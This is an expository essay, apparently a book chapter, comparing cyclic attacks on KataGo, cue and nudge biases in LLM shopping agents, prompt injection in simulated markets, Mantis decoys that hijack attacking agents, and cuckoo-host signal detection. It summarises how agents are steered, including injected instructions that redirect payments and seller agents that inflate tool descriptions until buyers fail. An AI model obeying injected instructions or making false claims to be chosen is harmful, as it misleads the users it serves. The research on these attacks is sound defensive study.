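The convolutional network had learned from human games instead of self-play, and it still misjudged rings. Self-play therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness, though a small network might also have lost some of these games through weaker play in general. A more likely common factor is that rings are rare in both kinds of training games. Wu reports that KataGo's judgement of rings changed dramatically within two months after its developers added them to a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games, which also suggests that it had seen too few. (Retraining did not end the problem, and fresh cyclic attacks still beat KataGo's network from May 2024 more often than not.)

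KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. This improvement may not extend to rings, which are rare in ordinary games. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested could compete with professionals but still lost to cyclic attacks. The older convolutional networks also remain in use; *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, uses a convolutional KataGo network as the opponent in its Go games.

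## Cue-driven choices by language-model agents

People can now delegate everyday errands to language-model agents. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI made them available on a cheaper subscription in December 2026. Meta offers a rival called Muse, and Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that both can access a user's email, logins and calendar.

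Sellers write much of what a language-model agent reads while it shops. They can't change the agent's policy, but they can choose the words it responds to, much as KataGo's attacker could influence KataGo only by placing stones. To find out which features affect the agent's choices, researchers build mock shops and randomly vary one feature of a product while keeping the rest the same. Ornithologists used the same method when they played begging calls beside a nest.

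### Position and badges

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight similar products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, attached badges at random, and changed the prices, ratings and review counts. Three models each made nearly 4,000 choices, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each product *j* has a score U_j, which adds up the contributions of its position, badges, price and so on. The agent picks the product with probability

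P(*j*) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)].

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the product's odds against one in the bottom row by e^1.224 ≈ 3.4. If all eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The fitted scores imply these shares instead:

| Model | Top left | Top row, second from left | Bottom right |
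|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 12% |

The best position on the page differs from model to model, but an "Overall Pick" badge, which represents the shop's own endorsement, helped with all three models. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the badge raised the selection rate to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" badge lowered the rate from 10% to 8% or 9%.

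The agents were not necessarily wrong to respond to these cues. In a real shop, an endorsement or a high place on the page may be decent evidence that a product is good, and nobody told the agents that the researchers had assigned both at random.

Some results are harder to defend, though. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 still picked a more expensive one about 9% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effects of position and badges also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain list of data, so the layout of the picture did not cause them.

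### What a sentence is worth

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how the wording of product listings affected the choices of 17 models. Each agent compared two products in separate browser tabs. In some trials the researchers added a line under one product's title saying, for instance, that it was a best seller or that experts recommended it. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each between the same products.

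This table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the chance that an agent chose the product with the added line:

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 10 |
| People | 10 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible than people. That is true of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but in ordinary pairs GPT-5 and o3 responded to the added line about as much as people did. The researchers' overall comparison also counts sensitivity to ratings and prices, and a user may well want an agent that reliably picks the cheaper of two similar products. (*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) also found that models overreact compared with people, in a game about gathering information before a choice.)

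The agents seemed to consult one feature at a time. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93 when the ratings were equal, which suggests that price mattered mainly when ratings gave no reason to choose either product. This differs from the grayling butterfly, which adds cues together so that more of one makes up for less of another. Instructions could also weaken a cue. When the researchers told the agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the added lines lost nearly all their effect.

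The large effects in the right-hand column may not reflect strong preferences. When two products have the same rating and price, even a very slight preference can decide the choice every time. An agent that chooses the product with the cue in 95% of such ties might still choose the other product if it were slightly cheaper.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured cues in money. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps. If S(*g*) is the share of trials in which the agent still picks it at a price *g* per cent higher, the cue's price-equivalent is

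the smallest *g* for which S(*g*) ≤ ½.

For GPT-4o choosing headphones, the results included these:

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the other product: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

When two products were otherwise tied, the agents nearly always chose the one with the claim of scarcity, but a 2% price difference was enough to cancel this effect. The last sentence decided fewer ties but could outweigh a much larger price difference. Relying on it is also the clearest error of the three, because the two products' sentences state the same fact, whereas a customer count, if true, could be evidence of quality.

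The effect of an endorsement on GPT-4o's choices depended on its relevance to the product. A recommendation from audio experts was worth about 20% of the price on headphones but only 2% on a coffee machine. More exaggerated claims were still worth more. A claim of 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%, and a claim to be the number one seller with 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. The wording changed along with the number, so the number alone may not explain the increase.

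Comparing models on this scale is tricky, because the price-equivalent depends on two things:

price-equivalent ≈ pull of the cue / sensitivity to price.

Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price of their rivals. This was largely because price had little effect on its choices, so it doesn't show that the sentences were unusually persuasive. Price strongly affected Claude Sonnet's choices, and the claim of 10,000 customers offset a price increase of only 1.8%.

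### Fast offers and high openings

Agents that talk to each other also respond to timing. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and then pay for an order. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each one about equally often.

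But the order of businesses' offers strongly affected which one agents chose. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, in the setting where its choices were most balanced, accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The researchers estimated that replying fast gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Accepting the first offer saves time and does no harm if the later ones are no better. It becomes a weakness when a worse business can win by replying sooner. Some indirect evidence suggests this happened. Customers did worse when their agents received a hundred search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suspect that more of the early offers then came from unsuitable businesses, though the extra text may also have confused the agents.

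In negotiations, later prices tend to move towards the first one. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that higher opening prices from a seller generally led to higher final prices, and that prices were lower when the buyer spoke first. An opening price can indicate what a seller will accept, so some reaction to it is reasonable. However, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in a trading experiment where the second side could have started at any price, but made first offers that clustered around the other side's existing offer.

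A pair of transcripts in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) shows how relying on a simple cue can hurt a seller. The rules made all three buyers open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, so the opening bids revealed almost nothing about their budgets. The untrained seller pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, who could spend up to $25.40, and ignored another who could spend up to $40.11.

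After reinforcement learning, the seller quoted its list price of $34.99 to each buyer and watched their responses. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00, and the seller eventually pushed it to $32.50. The seller captured 85% of the available gain, compared with under 2% before training. This strategy is closer to good bargaining than to an exploit like the cyclic attack on KataGo, since testing every buyer would help a seller against almost anyone.

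### Which biases survive in newer models

Models are updated often, and an update can change their biases. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the page, but the official release favoured the top. A seller that had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost its advantage when Google replaced the preview.

The crudest position bias, picking the first option whatever it is, now seems to be mostly a problem of small models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each presented in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, and more capable models did so more consistently. Their choices still differed. On the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the much smaller Phi-4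 Mini at $393.

The hotels differed a lot in price and quality, so a mild preference for the first one would rarely have decided the choice. Buecheler and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favoured the first of two identical products, but a price difference of about 3% offset this preference in the models most sensitive to price. On Allouah and colleagues' page of eight products, moving a product up to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price for two of the three models. The strength of position bias therefore depends heavily on the page as well as the model.

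Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether more reasoning helps. Agents built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, bought groceries in a simulated shop. For each item they chose between two products. The shop either preselected one of them or labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Without either cue, the agents picked the target product half the time, as the design ensured. With the cues, they picked it this often:

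| Cue | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The averages combine very different results. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted preselected products 48% of the time instead of 84%, which removed the bias. But GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the satisfaction label more often, with its rate rising from 91% to 99%.

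Halimeh and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that redirects a bias instead of removing it. But a satisfaction rating, if true, is good evidence about a product, whereas preselection is weak evidence. An agent that reasons more might therefore be right to rely more on the rating and less on the default. However, anyone who can write a false rating can then steer the agent more easily.

### Sellers that adapt

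An agent's bias is exploitable if someone can gain by changing what the agent sees. Allouah and colleagues tested this by giving a second model one product's description and its competitors' sales figures. The second model, instructed not to invent features, rewrote the description to appeal to the shopping agent. The researchers then repeated the same 200 shopping trips with the new text.

The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the best one raised the product's share by 23.6 points. Each rewrite was a single attempt, and a seller that kept testing new versions might do better.

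In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let sellers keep trying to get their tools chosen. The market offered ten real software tools, all described as retrieving data from Amazon. Buyers' agents had to pick a tool for each of 360 questions about details such as a product's price or sales rank, and could see only the tools' descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every product, so they knew which choices would succeed. Choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and choosing the best tool for each question would succeed 98% of the time.

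In each round, every seller's agent saw all the descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool, and could rewrite its own description. Its only instruction was to be selected more often. With all five models the researchers tried as sellers, the agents ended up claiming more kinds of data in their descriptions, including kinds the tools usually failed to return.

The exaggeration stayed mild with four of the models, and buyers did as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from useless ones. Buyers relied on list order instead, and their success dropped from 89% to about 30%. In a second market, for Instagram data, their success fell from 77% to 40%.

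The buyers in every case were Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. The cases differed in what the sellers were willing to do to be chosen. Most reed warbler nests hold no cuckoo, but in this market every seller could add false claims at no cost. Each session also ended with the first choice, so the buyers could not learn from it, whereas a real customer could drop a tool that had failed.

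Making false claims expensive can help. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers could advertise high quality and deliver low quality, and buyers could see their past ratings. A seller that cheats in this way receives the same price as an honest one and saves the difference in production cost, C_high − C_low. If it has also put up a deposit, E, which it loses when a buyer successfully challenges the claim, cheating pays only if

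C_high − C_low > *p* × E,

where *p* is the chance of a successful challenge. Ratings alone did not stop the sellers from cheating, but deposits reduced it. This matches Biernaskie and colleagues' point that a signal is easier to trust when faking it harms the faker.

Platforms can also benefit from these biases, since they control the order in which products are listed. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a platform and sellers that each learn to exploit a shopping agent. The simulation assumes that the agent gives far more weight to list position than to quality and price, so it illustrates what such a bias could lead to but is not evidence that real agents have it.

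Nearly all of these results come from constructed markets. Tang and colleagues used real tools and agents that people use at work, but they invented the competition between sellers. The closest thing to evidence from real use is an experiment cited by Buecheler and colleagues, in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its rivals'. As more sellers used such pages, the assistants recommended all of those sellers' products less often. None of this work measures what Dots or Muse buy for their users.

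### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to score another's work, and the judge's biases can also be exploited. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) lists three known biases: judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to what they would have written. If a developer trains a model on scores from a judge that favours long answers, the model can raise its score by padding. Nobody has to intend this, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

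A narrower question leaves less room for such biases. Tang and colleagues asked their judge only which of twelve kinds of data a short description mentioned, and a second judge from another company agreed on at least 97% of these decisions.

### Instructions hidden in a page

A seller can also try to take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. An agent that obeys these instructions has mistaken the seller's text for an order, and may stop doing the user's task altogether. The instructions provide no evidence about the product, whereas a best-seller claim, if true, is at least some reason to buy. An agent that gives such a claim too much weight is still trying to choose a good product for its user.

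Bansal and colleagues tested persuasion and injected instructions in their market. Some businesses added false credentials, invented reviews or frightening claims about competitors to their descriptions, and others added instructions addressed to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the persuasion but was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful instructions. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all payments to the business that used them. False credentials and reviews also won extra payments from the two smaller models.

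Resistance to persuasion therefore does not guarantee resistance to injected instructions. The two can be hard to tell apart, however, because the more forceful instructions also contained false warnings about competitors, and an agent that believed the warnings might avoid those competitors without obeying the instructions.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why the best models resisted invented reviews here, while a satisfaction label swayed nearly every agent in Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop. Bansal and colleagues' agents had to find the business that offered particular dishes or services at the lowest price, and could ask about each of these. The grocery shoppers only had to select whichever product they preferred, so the label could influence their choice much more. A user who gives precise requirements may therefore be harder to exploit through an agent than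 one who asks for "a good stapler".

### Decoys for attacking agents

Defenders can exploit the same weaknesses when the attacker is an agent. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) present Mantis, a system designed to protect computers from attacking agents. Mantis sets up fake services that look easy to break into, which are meant to attract an agent before it finds a real weakness. The paper introduces these decoys with a quotation about instincts that respond to signals "not objects", which it attributes to Tinbergen without citing a source.

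Pasquini and colleagues modelled their decoys on services that often appear in public hacking competitions, where an obvious flaw is usually there for contestants to find. Language models have learned from write-ups of these competitions, so an agent may treat an obvious flaw as a good place to start, even on a defended computer, where the flaw may be bait.

Once the agent has broken into a decoy, Mantis sends it hidden instructions that either trap it in pointless work or turn it against its own operator's machine. In tests on isolated machines, with attackers built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the defence worked more than 95% of the time. That figure measures the combined effect of the false signs of weakness and the hidden instructions, not how well the false signs would work alone. The researchers noticed that agents were easier to manipulate after they had made some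 progress with an attack, which is why Mantis waits until the agent has broken in.

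## Whether one exploit works on many agents

A defender who sets up decoys usually doesn't know which model an attacking agent will run on, and a seller doesn't know which model will do a customer's shopping. Both would like an exploit that works on most models. When an exploit found against one agent also works on another, this is called transfer.

Transfer affects how well people can protect themselves by using several agents. Suppose that a purchase goes ahead only if two agents approve it, and that a trick fools each of them with probability *p*. If the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, the trick gets past both with probability

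*p*² + *ρ* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If an exploit works on each of two agents with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance that it works on both is 1% when their failures are uncorrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. In the last case, the second agent adds no protection. Users can escape an exploit that works on a single agent by switching to another, but switching is less likely to help when the exploit works on most agents.

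### From KataGo to other Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic attacker only against KataGo, which it beats by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. They then tested it against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs searched deeply enough to win most of their games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

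These rates are far below the attacker's 97% against KataGo, but an ordinary player of its strength would expect to win no games at all. The samples are too small to show whether Leela Zero is more vulnerable than ELF OpenGo. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker that can keep trying. At 6.1% a game, the chance of at least one win in 11 games is

1 − 0.939¹¹ ≈ 50%.

A person did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone.

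That program was a customised KataGo, so these wins show that the attack works on a version the team had not set up, but not that it works on other programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it examined 100,000 positions per move, which is better evidence that the attack transfers. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Why the idea transfers better than the policy

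The attacker plans by drawing its opponent's replies from KataGo's network, and it went on doing this when it played Leela Zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a trap works only if 20 replies in a row go as predicted. If each prediction is right 99.9% of the time, the trap works in

0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

of games. If a different program makes each prediction right only 87% of the time, it works in

0.87²⁰ ≈ 6%.

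The real attacker can replan after every move, so it doesn't depend on one long prediction. But the example shows how modest differences between two programs could make an attack fail even when it exploits a weakness they share.

Pelrine's version of the attack is a short plan that doesn't specify exact moves. The player gets the program to build a ring, surrounds it, and holds enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring decides the game. In one game against KataGo, the ring still had a gap, so Pelrine created a position in which filling the gap was KataGo's best move. A player who understands the goal can find another way to reach it when the program does something unexpected.

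Pelrine is also a far better player than the attacker, which plays like a novice. Skill alone can't explain the results, since even the best professionals almost never beat these programs by normal play, but it probably helped. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a flexible plan from the benefit of stronger moves. Letting the attacker's search simulate Leela Zero instead of KataGo would be a cleaner test.

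### When an attack fails on a close relative

Exploits can fail to transfer even between networks from the same training run. Wang and colleagues trained some attackers against KataGo's latest network and others against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each attacker did better against the network it had trained on, even when that network was the stronger of the two.

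An attack can fail against an agent that has the weakness it targets. By the end of its training, the attacker that gets KataGo to pass too early won over 99% of games against the latest network but only about 22% against an older one. Yet the older network, playing without search, lost every game to a simple program that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win. Almost all these losses disappeared when the researchers stopped the network from passing early. So the older network had the same weakness, in an even cruder form, and the trained attacker had become too specialised to exploit it reliably.

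Tseng and colleagues found a similar gap with their transformer. The original cyclic attacker won only 2.5% of games when the transformer examined 512 positions per move. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% even when the transformer examined 65,536 positions per move, so the first result did not show that the new design was nearly immune.

The transformer has no convolutional layers and learned only from games against itself, so it can't have picked up the mistake by imitating a convolutional program.

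Attacks can also transfer better to older versions of an agent than to newer ones. Tseng and colleagues alternately retrained a KataGo network and its attacker for nine rounds. Later attackers could usually beat earlier versions of the network, but earlier attackers usually lost to later versions that used some search. An attack that beats a newer defence may therefore still work on agents that have not been updated.

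### Mistakes that language models share

For language models, much of the evidence is indirect and concerns how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

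Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that models are alike, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would agree on those too. But models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more than other pairs, and the questions alone can't explain that difference.

More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. This may mean that models are becoming more alike as they improve. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the agreement, since good models would tend to give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong.

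Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because the judge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps, but a model that learns to exploit one judge's errors may still fool a judge from another company.

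In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. This is weaker evidence of similar reasoning than it seems, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes every model's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, however differently they reasoned.

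Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, come closer to identifying a cause. They compared open models from ten developers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

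Much of this agreement probably arose because post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job. But it also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. The researchers indicated age through the graduation date, so changing one line of a CV shifted most of the models' choices in the same direction.

Bone and colleagues also examined versions of one model family, Olmo, from partway through post-training. The bias against older applicants grew during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. The model's ability to choose qualified applicants also improved most during this stage. Developers seeking that improvement may therefore introduce the same bias without copying one another.

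How similar models' choices are also depends on their incentives. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that, without a reward for agreeing or disagreeing, models' choices were much more alike than people's. When there was such a reward, the models adjusted how similar their choices were.

### Cues that help with one model and hurt with another

Experiments with shopping agents test transfer more directly, because researchers can show the same cue to many models. Cherep and colleagues found that a higher customer rating made 14 of 17 models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. These included GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. A seller who can fake ratings therefore has little need to know which model a shopping agent runs on.

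Exploiting position on the page works less reliably across models. Allouah and colleagues found that all three of their models favoured the top row, but the favoured columns differed between models, so a column that helps a product with one model can hurt it with another.

Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Most of the sentences that swayed the text models did not sway Jev, but the strongest claims about a product's popularity still worked.

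Ratings and sales figures may influence many models because they are real evidence of quality in much of what people write about products, and any model trained on such text can learn to use them. The second column is not inherently better than the first, so a preference between columns is more likely to be an accident of one model's training. If this is right, the cues that transfer best between models will often be useful ones, which developers can't simply train their models to ignore.

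### Cuckoo calls in unfamiliar nests

Biologists can test whether an exploit transfers between species by playing a parasite's begging calls to birds that the parasite rarely or never uses as hosts. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* cites a 2021 experiment by Li and Hauber in which red-winged blackbirds brought more food in response to common cuckoo calls than to cowbird calls. These blackbirds live in the Americas, where cowbirds parasitize them and common cuckoos do not breed. In an earlier experiment, the calls of shiny cowbirds, a South American species, increased feeding by house wrens, which are hosts, and by great tits, which are not.

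Barn swallows in north-eastern China, which are only occasional hosts of cuckoos, responded in the opposite way. The researchers played calls beside 93 nests over three breeding seasons. Males brought less food when they heard a cuckoo chick's calls, whether swallows or reed warblers had raised the chick. Females brought less only when reed warblers had raised it.

The result for swallow-raised cuckoos rests on a recording of a single chick, and the experiment doesn't show why the calls deterred the swallows. Recordings of swallow chicks had no consistent effect on feeding either, so swallows may not use sound the way reed warblers do. The cuckoo's call therefore doesn't work on every species, but it can work on one that has no history with cuckoos. Such a species has had no chance to evolve a defence against the call, though cuckoos have also had no chance to adapt the call to it.

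### Specialists and generalists

Common cuckoos lay eggs that resemble their host's, but this exploit transfers badly because an egg that one host mistakes for its own may stand out in another host's nest. The species uses many hosts, and its females belong to separate lineages that each specialise in one host or a few similar ones. Daughters seem to inherit their egg pattern largely from their mothers, probably in part through a chromosome that only females carry, so a female can mate with a male from any lineage and still have daughters whose eggs resemble the host's.

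Some cuckoo chicks can instead adapt to a new host as they grow. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes an experiment with Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose newly hatched chicks sound like the young of its usual host, a fairy-wren. When researchers moved chicks to thornbill nests, the chicks' calls became more varied and then came to resemble those of young thornbills, even though there were no thornbill chicks in the nest to copy. The foster parents probably brought more food after calls that happened to sound like a young thornbill's, which rewarded the cuckoo for repeating them.

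This is trial-and-error learning, much like the extra training that let the cyclic attacker beat the transformer. Great spotted cuckoos, which mainly use magpies as hosts, did not change the pitch or timing of their calls to match a new host. Flexible calls may be more useful to a parasite with many hosts, but ten Cate warns that biologists have studied too few species to be sure.

A single parasite may also combine general and specialised signals. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues recorded young cuckoos living in groups of babblers in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026). Between feeds, cuckoos living with brown babblers, their main host in the region, made calls that a statistical model matched to young brown babblers 91% of the time. Cuckoos living with a less common host mostly lacked such a match. But the calls young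 birds made while taking food were broadly similar across the West African hosts.

Redondo and colleagues suggest that the calls between feeds help the group accept the cuckoo. If so, asking for food works in much the same way with every host, but the cuckoo needs a signal suited to the particular group to pass as a member. This is still tentative because the recordings come from only a few birds.

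Cowbirds provide a clearer contrast. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* (Soler, Pérez-Contreras and colleagues, 2014) mentions that the baywing, a South American bird, feeds young screaming cowbirds after they leave the nest but refuses to feed young shiny cowbirds. Screaming cowbirds specialise in this host, and their young look and sound like its own. The young of shiny cowbirds, a generalist species, lack this resemblance.

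### Magpies that feed cuckoos they did not raise

Soler and colleagues mainly studied transfer between members of one host species. Great spotted cuckoo fledglings sometimes get food from magpies other than their foster parents. The researchers moved eight fledglings an average of 7 kilometres away and released seven others where they had caught them. Over the next two weeks, they found only one bird dead in each group. Since cuckoos of this age don't seem to feed themselves, unfamiliar magpies must have fed the ones that were moved.

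But only some magpies do this. In 56 territories, the researchers put out a stuffed young cuckoo and played begging calls beside it. Magpies looking after young cuckoos tried to feed the stuffed one in 23% of trials and attacked or scolded it in 19%. Magpies looking after their own young never tried to feed it and were aggressive in 70% of trials.

In a separate study with marked birds, every adult magpie seen feeding other magpies' cuckoos had raised only cuckoos that year. Magpies that had lost their broods did not feed these cuckoos, so having no young to feed was not enough to make a magpie respond.

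The same call can therefore lead one magpie to feed the caller and another to attack it, depending on which chicks each has been raising. This counts against the idea that the call is an irresistible stimulus. It also means testing a few members of a species could give a poor estimate of how many are exploitable.

### What vulnerable agents have in common

Go offers the best evidence about what causes a shared weakness, because researchers have varied the training method, the data and the network's design. Every kind of network they tried misjudged rings of stones, which suggests that the cause is the rarity of large rings in ordinary games rather than self-play or convolutional layers.

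Human players also see few large rings yet handle them easily, so rarity alone can't explain the weakness. The weakness seems to arise only when a task rarely presents the difficult case and the learner generalises badly to it. Both conditions could hold for many networks, even if their developers never shared code or data.

For language models, Spiro suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the forecasting results can't distinguish between them. Bone and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it follows the same models through post-training. It suggests that similar training goals can create a shared bias even among competitors. In birds, the common factor may be the task of feeding hungry chicks, which many species solve by responding to begging.

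An exploit is more likely to transfer when it relies on a cue that the task or the data makes useful to every victim. The attacker will probably have to adapt an exploit that relies on the details of one victim's policy, but this may not hinder the attacker much. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an exploit on a program that anyone can download and then use it on one whose workings are secret. Pelrine needed only the records of games against KataGo to learn an attack that also beat Leela Zero.

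## When it pays a host to accept a parasite

A reed warbler can avoid raising a cuckoo by throwing the cuckoo's egg out of the nest. But the cuckoo's egg resembles the warbler's own eggs, which also vary, so a warbler that rejects every slightly odd egg will lose some of its own. If cuckoos are rare enough, these losses outweigh the benefit, and the warbler does better to risk raising a cuckoo.

Biologists analyse this trade-off with signal detection theory, which began as a way to separate messages from noise. A host can make an acceptance error by keeping a parasite's egg, or a rejection error by throwing out its own. In 1989, H. Kern Reeve used the theory to predict the best acceptance threshold, which is how different an egg or chick can be from the host's own before the host rejects it. The idea applies to many kinds of recognition. In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold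 models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) give the example of honeybees, which let in more nestmates and more strangers when nectar is plentiful and robbers do less harm.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a host compares a suspect egg with a mental template of its own eggs and gets a number *x* for how different the egg looks. For its own eggs, *x* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For parasitic eggs, the curve has the same variance but a mean of *d*, so a small *d* means close mimicry. The host rejects the egg if *x* is above a threshold *t*.

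Let *p* be the chance that the egg is parasitic, *A* the loss from accepting a parasite and *R* the loss from rejecting one's own egg. The average loss is

L(*t*) = (1 − *p*) · *R* · [1 − Φ(*t*)] + *p* · *A* · Φ(*t* − *d*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The first term comes from rejection errors and the second from acceptance errors.

Raising *t* a little saves some of the host's own eggs but lets in some parasites. At the best threshold the two effects cancel:

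(1 − *p*) · *R* · φ(*t*) = *p* · *A* · φ(*t* − *d*).

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, which is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2). The ratio φ(*t* − *d*)/φ(*t*) therefore equals exp(*dt* − *d*²/2), and taking logarithms gives

*t* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) · ln[(1 − *p*)*R* / (*pA*)].

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second raises the threshold when parasites are rare or do little harm, and lowers it when they are common or very harmful.

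For example, let *A* = 4 and *R* = 1, so that raising a parasite is four times as bad as losing one good egg. If cuckoos lay in a fifth of nests and each of those nests then holds one cuckoo egg among four, the chance that any given egg is a cuckoo's is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A host that has just seen a cuckoo at a nest with three eggs should put the chance closer to 0.3. The best thresholds are:

| Situation | *t* | Parasitic eggs accepted | Own eggs rejected |
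|---|---|---|---|
| Rough mimicry (*d* = 2), *p* = 0.05 | 1.78 | 41% | 4% |
| Rough mimicry (*d* = 2), *p* = 0.3 | 0.73 | 10% | 23% |
| Close mimicry (*d* = 0.5), *p* = 0.05 | 3.37 | 99.8% | 0.04% |

In the first case, the host accepts two in five parasitic eggs, and any stricter rule would increase its average loss. That loss is 0.12 per egg, compared with 0.20 if it accepted every egg. With close mimicry, the best threshold barely reduces the loss, so the host might as well accept every egg without inspecting it.

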